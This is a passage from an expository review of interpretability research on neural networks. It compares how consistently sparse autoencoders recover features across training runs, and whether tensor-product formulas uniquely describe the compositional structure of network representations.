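Song and colleagues used a different measure, the average similarity between paired decoder directions, and reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is an average, not the share of latents that matched. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and about 8% were below 0.34. Less similar pairs also differed more in meaning. When a language model rated from 1 to 10 how closely the explanations of paired latents matched, the least similar pairs averaged 1.7 and the most similar 8.3. For each type of SAE, the team reported the settings that gave the highest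 agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what is achievable than to what a typical user would get.

| Model and place | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | 131,000 | Latents that match in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward network | 32,768 | Latents that match in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Latents that match in encoder and decoder | under 2% |
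| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Latents that match in decoder | 75% |
| Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average similarity of paired decoder directions | 0.80 |

The Pythia-70M result is Jedryszek and Crook's, for SAEs without the penalty that they were testing.

The studies also disagree about which design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the original design, which penalizes the sum of the latents' activations, was more stable than TopK, and Gerasimov and colleagues agree. In their GPT-2 experiments, with about 62 latents active at a time, 81% of the latents in the original design were stable and 0.3% were unstable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. The conflict may come from latents that almost never activate, which match poorly between runs. Song and colleagues' SAEs of the original design had many of these latents, and an average over all latents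 counts them as much as the others.

Even where the original design is clearly more stable, it is less accurate. It accounted for 83% of the variation in GPT-2's vectors, compared with 89% for TopK. Principal component analysis, an old method that splits vectors along the directions in which they vary most, is an extreme case of this trade-off. It gives the same directions every time, but it forces them to be perpendicular, and the features of a network in superposition cannot all be perpendicular.

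### Which latents come back

Latents that activate often tend to recur. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average similarity between partners rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. In GPT-2, stable latents were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency but with many exceptions, including orphans that activated more often than most shared latents.

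Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write explanations for both groups. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group 88% of the time from the explanation alone.

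To see how much the unstable latents matter, the team deleted latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents activate less often. Removing unstable latents barely affected the accuracy of the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing stable ones did much more damage. Any of the 96 SAEs would therefore give much the same picture of the main content of GPT-2's vectors. The result is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare behaviour, because the test averages over ordinary text, where a latent that activates once in a million words has almost no effect on the score.

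Song and colleagues' synthetic data suggests why rare features are unstable. When they gave an SAE 80 latents for 800 true features, it had to leave most of them out, and the average similarity between runs fell to 0.60. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the SAEs recovered the true features well (0.95) but matched one another less closely (0.77), because several latents could match the same feature equally well and different runs learned different ones. A single SAE can have both problems, with more latents than it needs for common features and too few for rare ones.

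### Making SAEs agree

Several groups have added constraints to make SAEs agree more. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs for vision models, which require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Nelson and colleagues report that this made dictionaries more similar across runs, while Song and colleagues warn that it may limit what the SAE can represent. Luke Marks and colleagues trained several SAEs side by side and rewarded them for agreeing. This can improve an SAE, but when training directly rewards agreement, that agreement is weak evidence that the shared features belong to the model.

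Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of latents that passed the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the version they examined most closely, so the number of reproducible latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that the penalty mainly works by finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents might learn similar features, but they did not test this. Steering with the surviving latents succeeded 13% of the time, up from 6%. That comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents they sampled from the penalized SAE, because the explanation step failed on them.

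Another approach is to keep only the latents that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's vectors almost as accurately as a standard SAE. But the training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable latents help with reconstruction and are not just mistakes.

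Nelson and colleagues designed their identifiable SAE around the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. It allows negative amounts, so the dictionary no longer needs pairs of opposite directions, and it penalizes sets of directions that nearly cancel out. A second version adds a multi-step encoder. On synthetic data, dictionaries from different runs of this second version had an average similarity of 0.999, against 0.61 for TopK, but the results on Pythia-160M were mixed.

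| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative amounts allowed, no other change | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Identifiable SAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Identifiable SAE, several-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative amounts accounted for the whole improvement, and the extra penalty slightly reduced it. The several-step encoder had the lowest error but the least stable dictionary. Real SAEs have much higher error than the theorem covers, and at that level a lower error does not necessarily bring more agreement. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training fails to find the best solution.

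The last column gives the overlap in active latents for the same input, which is the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. Each SAE had 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs shared about 23. Although the average similarity of their dictionaries was 0.81, their descriptions of a given input differed in about two-fifths of their parts.

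### Larger and smaller dictionaries

The dictionary size that researchers choose also affects what the SAE finds. The best-known effect is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic in which a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

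If splitting were the only effect, dictionaries of different sizes would describe the same parts at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compared the decoder direction of each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar one in the smaller SAE, and called the latent novel if the similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, so the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding a reconstruction latent usually increased the error because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Reconstruction latents therefore had to replace their counterparts, and Leask and colleagues swapped whole groups of related latents at once. By adding and swapping latents, they converted an SAE with 768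 latents step by step into one with 12,288, and both kinds of change reduced the error on average.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE did especially badly on text where this latent was active. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and the features they miss are not just finer versions of the ones they have. The count depends on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data. They used a different threshold, 0.4, for SAEs on Gemma 2.

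An incomplete dictionary can be part of a single correct larger one, so incompleteness does not threaten uniqueness. Composition is a more serious problem, because larger SAEs sometimes merge parts that a smaller one keeps separate. Some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents of a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent resembles both "blue" and "square".

Absorption is a partial merger of two latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by including the "starts with L" direction in the "lion" latent and leaving the general one inactive. The general latent then means "starts with L, except for lion", and a list of its strongest examples wouldn't reveal the exception. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect in 2024, found such gaps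 in SAEs of language models. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains much of the disagreement between seeds, because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves.

If larger dictionaries contain mergers, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The direction for "Einstein" split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

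To check that such lists were meaningful, the team gave a language model the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's own explanation out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are related to the latent they describe. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so the model only had to recognize that a list about scientists and Germany fits Einstein better than it fits something unrelated, such as punctuation.

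The meta-SAE accounted for 55.47% of the variation in the decoder directions, so its parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent's direction from another's. This matters for the claim that the "Einstein" latent is not atomic, because the latent's direction is the sum of "scientist", "Germany" and the other parts plus a large remainder. That remainder may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists.

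The part that the meta-SAE does capture also has more than one possible explanation. GPT-2 may build its representation of Einstein from a direction for scientists and one for Germany. Or it may have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to those for other scientists, because the model uses them in similar ways. A meta-SAE would find a shared "scientist" direction in either case. In Dummett's terms, the scientist part would be a constituent in the first case and a component, a pattern that the Einstein direction shares with others, in the second. Leask and colleagues have some evidence that the parts are not an accident of the meta-SAE. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, and substituting those ordinary directions made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. The ordinary SAE and the meta-SAE therefore find similar coarse directions,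 although they are the same kind of method and share a preference for sparsity.

### Noise or a choice of basis?

SAEs trained with different seeds might learn different latents because some latents are noise, spurious patterns that reduce the SAE's error. They might also differ because several sets of directions fit the data equally well, just as any two perpendicular axes can describe a plane.

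Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stable latents could arise from noise by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. These SAEs had hardly any stable latents, whereas SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 had a large group of them across a wide range of similarity thresholds. The stable latents therefore reflect something GPT-2 acquired in training. Many latents from the random network still received explanations that scored well, so explanation scores did not distinguish the two networks.

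Other standard scores are also poor at telling a learned dictionary from an arbitrary one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored nearly the same as ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well explanations predicted a latent's behaviour, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a given concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a causal test, which edits one fact about a subject (such as the country Paris is in) and checks that other facts stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on such benchmarks do not establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. The results also matter for uniqueness, because each random start gives a different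 dictionary and these scores would give hardly any reason to choose between them.

The restricted directions were not simply random, though. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that start. SAEs with completely frozen directions did much worse, accounting for 58% of the variation, against 79% for the restricted SAEs and 85% for the ordinary ones. Limited movement from the starting point may also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. If two latents start out perpendicular to each other and to a feature, and each turns toward that feature until it reaches a similarity of 0.6, their similarity to each other is only 0.36, so they count as different under the 0.7 rule. Some orphans may therefore be poor approximations of the same feature. This is speculative, but Korznikov and colleagues did observe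 that the directions of ordinary SAEs stay near their starting points, and it would fit with Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases agreement.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data built from 3,200 known feature directions, so the correct decomposition was known. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and three other current designs recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. An SAE's failure to find a unique decomposition is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

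Unstable latents may reflect a choice of basis, since their individual directions differ from run to run but lie in nearly the same subspace, a flat region of the full space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best contained the directions of one SAE's unstable latents, and it contained those of other SAEs almost as well. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The 80 were recovered in nearly every run, while the latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

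This is a plausible mechanism, but the region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. Any subspace that large contains a good part of every vector, so the recurrence is less striking than it would be for a few shared planes. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

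The synthetic plane had 20 true directions. The SAEs failed to find them, but the team partly recovered them by collecting examples in which only one unstable latent was active. A basis that seems arbitrary from SAE results may therefore still be determined by the data.

For some concepts, however, there may be no such fact. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and years. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for such a concept lie along a curve or a curved surface, which the paper calls a manifold. These curves affect the model's output. When the researchers moved a vector gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

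Suppose a concept's vectors fill a circle evenly. Three directions 120° apart can reconstruct every point on it, using at most two of them at a time in positive amounts. Rotating all three by 60° gives an equally good reconstruction with the same average sparsity penalty, so the data give no reason to prefer either set. But each rotated direction has a similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest neighbour among the originals, so by the usual rule the two dictionaries have no latent in common. The days of the week are an easier case because they form seven separate points, and training favours an SAE with one latent pointing at each day.

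Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that none captured a manifold with as few latents as its dimensions required. The SAEs covered each manifold with many overlapping latents, each active on a limited stretch. For years, most SAEs learned some latents that were active for years with the same last digit and others that were active for a particular decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can cover the same curve in different, equally valid ways, which would make instability natural. Their evidence supports the claims that the curves exist and that SAEs break them up, but they did not compare seeds, so they have not yet shown that this causes the instability.

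If they are right, the curve is the same in every run and only its division into latents varies. Researchers would then need to identify which latents belong to the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues did this by looking for latents that are active together either more often or less often than their overall frequencies would predict. On a test with three known manifolds, this separated the groups clearly, while grouping latents by how similar their directions are did not. They call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

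Dictionaries can also differ in when their latents activate, even where the decoder directions agree. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and found that near-duplicate decoder directions were most common among the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction. In a typical SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average. These latents were also slightly harder to explain. Given only the explanation, a language model ranked three examples correctly by activation 61.8% of the time for these latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

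Some near-duplicates had very different encoders and were active on different inputs, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The similarity was 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions. One latent was active on 316 tokens and the other on 57, but they were active together on only 7. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's vectors where neither latent was active, the two directions had nearly the same effect on the next-word predictions.

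If another SAE has a single latent that covers both contexts, either of these latents would count as a match for it under a rule that compares only decoders. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, at most one of them could match it, and perhaps neither.

Zhang and Wang want a one-to-one match between concepts and latents, but say researchers can check for it only against a list of concepts fixed in advance at a stated level of detail. For the two latents in Pythia, researchers would first have to decide whether "the" and "whose" are one concept or two. The latents seem to represent two concepts based on the inputs that activate them, but one based on their effects on the model's output.

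## Can several structural analyses fit the same network?

An SAE's dictionary is a flat list, so "cats" as a subject and "cats" as an object may appear as two unrelated latents. In structural analysis, a researcher instead starts by proposing what the parts are and how they fit together, then builds vectors to that plan and checks whether they can replace the network's own. The plan is usually a tensor product representation (TPR), which solves the binding problem by multiplying each filler's vector with its role's vector and adding up the results. But the TPR formula doesn't specify what the roles are, so a researcher can try several sets of roles on one network, and more than one may pass the replacement test.

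### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy and colleagues test such plans with a method called DISCOVER. Their simplest case is a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the list and produces a single vector of 64 numbers. A decoder writes out the reversed list using only that vector, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order.

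The researcher first chooses a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions that the network distinguishes. The fillers are the letters themselves. The researcher then trains a second model to match the encoder's vector for each list as closely as possible, using only the formula W(s) + b, where s is a TPR. Training adjusts the filler vectors f, the role vectors r, the output matrix W and the offset b. Finally, the researcher gives the original decoder the formula's vectors in place of the encoder's and measures how often it writes the entire list correctly. Because the decoder doesn't change, it can succeed only if the formula's vectors carry the information in the form it already uses.

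McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Wickelroles | start _ M | Q _ Z | M _ C | Z _ end | 729 |
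| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

In the bidirectional scheme, (1, 2) is the role of a letter with one letter before it and two after it. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify a letter's position by the letters next to it. The bag-of-words scheme keeps the letters and discards their order. The last column gives the number of roles needed to cover every list of one to six letters.

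The team trained ten networks to reverse lists of letters, each from a different random start, and tested every scheme on each network. With bidirectional roles, accuracy never fell below 99.98%. Right-to-left roles came close and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to write the last letter first. The bag-of-words scheme failed. The team then tested four kinds of network on three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving letters from the two ends of the list. Bidirectional roles averaged above 0.99 in 11 of these 12 combinations and 0.973 in the other.

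The results are impressive because a TPR is a rigid formula. With left-to-right roles, the vector for Q M Z minus the one for Q S plus the one for V S must equal the vector for V M Z, whatever values training finds, because the other terms cancel. Most ways of encoding lists don't satisfy such equations. More adjustable numbers also don't guarantee a better fit. Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in all 12 combinations, despite having 729 roles to the other scheme's 21.

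### Fitting a language model

Language models are harder to imitate because they produce a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the vectors in all 25 layers for every token that varied between prompts or followed one that did.

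Under the most accurate scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones, in roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", and the role of "spy" would be something like "subject noun, seen from the verb". With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.36% of the model's own on every task.

A simpler scheme, which only counts positions from both ends of the text so far, did nearly as well on the sentence tasks. In another experiment, the team took the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven language models, including GPT-OSS, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. Position-counting roles fitted these vectors much better than syntactic roles did, even when the separate network had to output the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words.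 So the best role scheme for a model can depend on which of its vectors one examines and on what the model is doing.

The same experiment shows that a formula can score very well on accuracy while its vectors differ noticeably from the model's. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the separate network reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's, although it had trained only on the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors have a TPR structure with noise in it, and that the formula supplies a clean version. That seems plausible, since the formula works from the actual words of the sentence.

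### Editing one part

If the formula describes parts that the network uses, a researcher should be able to change one part and leave the rest alone. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to do this, which the later work calls constituent surgery. To change Z to U in the list Q M Z, the researcher subtracts the formula's vector for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and adds the formula's vector for "U in third place". This usually changes every number in the network's vector. The decoder should then behave as if the input had been Q M U. On the letter networks, these edits worked almost every time.

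McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. The researchers could also move the same word to a different role in a sentence. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding it as an adjective of the subject should make the model treat the economists as the polite ones. Moves like this succeeded 98% of the time when the task was to change a sentence's tense.

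Surgery can also help to decide between two schemes that fit about equally well. Take these two edits:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical positions. If GPT-OSS stored only word order, the vector that produces one edit should also produce the other. For this pair, each vector worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was weaker elsewhere. When the sentences contained relative clauses and the adjective moved backwards, the wrong vector still worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other. This is good evidence that grammatical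 position matters, but some of the model's vectors may well combine it with word order. Even a perfect score would not rule out other accounts of how the model computes its answer.

### Combinations that the formula never saw

A good fit doesn't prove that a network builds its vectors from separate fillers and roles. The network might store an unrelated vector for each pair, such as "Q in first place" and "Q in second place", and the formula could fit those vectors too. If the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, W can act as a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair.

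To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while training the formula, although the network had been trained on them. For example, they left out A in first place, C in third and D in fourth, then tested the formula on lists such as A M C D Q W. If the network stores an unrelated vector for each pair, the formula's training data contain no information about the three missing vectors. The best strategy is then to place M, Q and W correctly and guess the order of A, C and D, which succeeds one time in six. With n withheld pairs in a list, the chance is 1/n!.

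All the letter networks except the Transformer trained to interleave clearly beat this baseline when lists contained several unseen pairs. So did GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. The team also checked the test on two encoders with known structure and random weights, one a TPR and the other with an unrelated vector for each pair. DISCOVER imitated both on familiar pairs, but only the TPR on unseen pairs.

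To get these results, the team often had to add a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. For each of three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on full-stop vectors with five unseen pairs from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. Formulas without the penalty had fitted such vectors well in the earlier experiment. Two formulas can therefore agree on the combinations used in training and disagree on all the others, and ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

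### What a good fit leaves open

More than one formula may pass all these tests, partly because a richer role scheme can imitate a simpler one. If a network uses left-to-right roles, a bidirectional formula can fit it perfectly by giving the same role vector to all pairs with the same first number, such as (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The formula then has 21 roles but only six distinct role vectors. The bidirectional scheme's high scores therefore don't show that all these networks use bidirectional roles. McCoy and colleagues point this out, and add that one scheme could fit all of GPT-OSS's layers even if each layer contains a different subset of the information in the scheme.

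Another reason is that the vectors don't determine the formula's own ingredients. Choose any invertible matrices A and B, and replace every filler vector f with Af and every role vector r with Br. Each number in Af ⊗ Br is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in f ⊗ r. A single matrix, written A ⊗ B, therefore turns all the old products into the new ones, and its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹. If we also replace W with W(A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹), then

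W(A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹)(Af ⊗ Br) = W(f ⊗ r)

Every pair makes the same contribution as before, so the two formulas give the same vector for every input, including unseen combinations. No experiment on the network's vectors or behaviour could distinguish the two formulas.

In the two-letter example, replacing the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (1, 1) and (1, −1) changes the vector for CA from (3, 1) to (4, 2). An output matrix that takes half the sum and half the difference of the two entries changes it back to (3, 1).

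This freedom limits how we can interpret the learned filler vectors. Suppose the vectors for Q and M are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If A leaves the first alone and sends the second to (1, 0.1), their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.995. So we can't use these vectors to judge whether the network "treats Q and M as similar". The contributions W(f ⊗ r) are better to study because they stay the same. Constituent surgery uses only these contributions, so it works equally well with either formula.

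When every input fills the same roles, even the contributions can change. For example, if every sentence has a subject, a verb and an object, adding a fixed vector c to every filler increases the sum of products by c ⊗ (r₁ + r₂ + r₃). This increase is the same for every sentence, so the offset b can cancel it. The same ambiguity lets us shift all the nouns one way and all the verbs the other without changing any two-word sentence. The difference between two fillers in the same role is still fixed, which is enough for replacing one noun with another. Including lists of different lengths usually removes the ambiguity, because the sum of the role vectors then varies.

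A good fit also doesn't show how the network combines a filler with its role. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, known collectively as vector symbolic architectures. For example, holographic reduced representations combine (a, b) with (c, d) to give (ac + bd, ad + bc), while multiply-add-permute gives (ac, bd). The tensor product gives (ac, ad, bc, bd), which contains all the products the other two use, so a suitable matrix W can turn it into either result. McCoy and colleagues report that all the major architectures are special cases of their formula in this sense. A successful fit therefore supports the whole family rather than any one member, and they say they are not committed to any of them. More generally, they aim to test whether networks use some TPR, not to settle which one.

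### What could choose among the fits

The most direct way to fix an overly rich role scheme is to simplify it until accuracy drops. For example, a researcher might make all the roles that start with 0 share one vector and check whether the decoder still works. McCoy and colleagues recommend simplifying schemes this way but do not try it. Researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, since right-to-left roles are only slightly worse than bidirectional ones for the reversing networks. Simplifying could also lead to more than one scheme. If every list had six letters, "first" and "sixth from last" would be the same position, so left-to-right and right-to-left roles would fit equally well with six roles each.

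The failure of a simpler scheme is often more informative than the success of a richer one. Left-to-right roles could not imitate the reversing networks, so we can reject them as a full account of those vectors. We can also say that the networks encode order, because the bag-of-words scheme failed. But this method only eliminates schemes that somebody has thought of. McCoy and colleagues ran into this limit with networks that sort letters into alphabetical order. The bag-of-words scheme now fitted fairly well, as one would expect when the original order is irrelevant. The best scheme depended on the kind of network:

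| Kind of network | Best scheme | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Alphabetical position | 0.979 |
| Recurrent | Wickelroles | 0.935 |
| Transformer | Alphabetical position | 0.871 |
| Transformer with a single-vector bottleneck | Wickelroles | 0.979 |

Several schemes improved on the bag-of-words scheme, so the networks might use a combination of them, or they might follow a TPR only roughly. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

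A researcher can let the formula learn a role scheme instead of supplying one. Soulos and colleagues did this with a method called ROLE, which they applied to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The learned structure closely approximated the network's vectors, and edits based on it changed the output as predicted. With this method, the analysis no longer depends on which role schemes the researcher can think of, but A, B and W can still be changed together, as in every formula of this kind. McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles by hand because they wanted to study how a network represents its features without also having to discover what the features are.

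### Why the way of combining needs a limit

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, considers the case where the analysis is known in advance. In one example, a network invents short strings of letters to describe objects, and each object comes with a correct description, such as "blue square". Andreas asks whether the strings reflect these descriptions, for example by always using "xx" for blue. His measure, tree reconstruction error, searches for the representations of "blue", "square" and the other basic terms that best reproduce the network's output when combined according to the given descriptions. The average remaining distance indicates how far the network departs from the given analysis.

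Andreas also proves that, for any method of this type, every analysis fits with zero error if each input has its own description and the parts may combine in any way. This is because one can define the combination of "blue" and "square" as whatever the network produces for a blue square. Andreas concludes that "some pre-commitment to a restricted composition function is essentially inevitable". In DISCOVER, the tensor product is this commitment, and the experiment with unrelated pair vectors shows what happens when the formula is too flexible for the commitment to restrict it.

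Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, propose charging for complexity instead of forbidding it. Their theory uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. To output a set of representations, a program could first write a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each one, then apply a rule that turns sentences into vectors, and finally correct the remaining errors. Its length is

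K(language) + K(sentences) + K(rule) + K(corrections)

where the language is the probability distribution that makes the sentences cheap to write. The parts of a representation are the symbols in the shortest such program. Elmoznino and colleagues stress that these parts are intrinsic to the representation, whereas Andreas's come from outside. Their score for compositionality is the total length divided by the length of the rule and the corrections, so it is high when a simple rule accounts for a complex set of vectors. A rule that lists a separate vector for every sentence grows exponentially with sentence length, which makes the score very low.

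This gives a principled way to compare role schemes. Extra roles make the rule longer, but if they improve accuracy, they make the corrections shorter. The program includes the role vectors once but a correction for every vector in the data, so with enough data, a small but real gain in accuracy saves more length than the extra roles add. If 21 roles are no more accurate than six, the six-role scheme gives the shorter program.

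Choosing the shortest description also gives a different answer from sparsity in the example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE's penalty favours nine latents, one for each combination, while the shortest description uses separate colours and shapes. If all the combinations are equally common, naming one of nine takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and so does naming one of three colours and one of three shapes. The difference in length comes from the vectors, which must also be described. There are nine for the combinations but only six for the colours and shapes. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the numbers are 10,000 and 200.

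Choosing the shortest description doesn't guarantee a single answer. Two programs can be equally short, as they would be if one assigned roles from left to right and the other from right to left in lists of equal length. Subtracting a fixed vector from every colour vector and adding it to every shape vector also leaves the length almost unchanged. The length depends slightly on the programming language, so the choice of language could determine which of two similarly short programs is shorter. The theory also assumes discrete symbols, so it describes continuous concepts such as temperature badly, although a continuous version may be possible.

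The larger problem is that nobody can compute the shortest program in general, and Elmoznino and colleagues did not try to estimate it for a trained network. They measured only synthetic data whose generating program they already knew and cases where someone supplies the sentences. In one case, two networks invented a language for describing objects. The language scored 1, the lowest possible value, when the networks trained normally, and higher when the researchers periodically reset them and made them learn the previous generation's language. In another, English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese sentences scored about the same, on the assumption that all five languages are equally expressive. These results show that the score gives sensible values, but for now researchers can't use it to choose a role scheme for GPT-OSS.

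### One formula behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a different reason to prefer TPRs: one fitted formula can reproduce the results of four popular methods. They fitted formulas to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, and to six larger models that read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef".

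Additive analogies are the easiest case. In the recurrent networks, the vector for the list 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, is close to the vector for 2 5 7. In a TPR, the vectors for 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 differ only by the change from 1 to 5 in second place, so adding that difference to the vector for 2 1 7 must give the vector for 2 5 7. The TPR formula can also compute the change directly, without running the network on the other two lists, and analogies built this way were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.

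Zhang and McCoy also construct linear probes from the formula. To identify the subject of a sentence, for example, they undo W, unbind the role of subject, and compare the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix. The constructed probes largely matched trained ones, including in the positions where they did worse.

An SAE follows from the formula if we assign one latent to each pair, such as "actor as subject". In activation patching, a researcher replaces a vector from one prompt with the corresponding vector from another and observes the effect on the output. The formula predicts the difference between the two vectors as a change of filler. In three language models, the effects of the predicted and actual replacements had a correlation of at least 0.9998.

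Trained and constructed SAEs give two decompositions of the same vectors. On ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, a trained TopK SAE accounted for 98.0% of the variation and the constructed SAE for 92.9%. But the constructed latents tracked the word in each position much better (99.8% against 72.5%). The second comparison favours the constructed SAE, because the list of correct concepts is exactly the set of pairs Zhang and McCoy used to build it. They conclude that an SAE's dictionary can have internal structure, since latents such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler.

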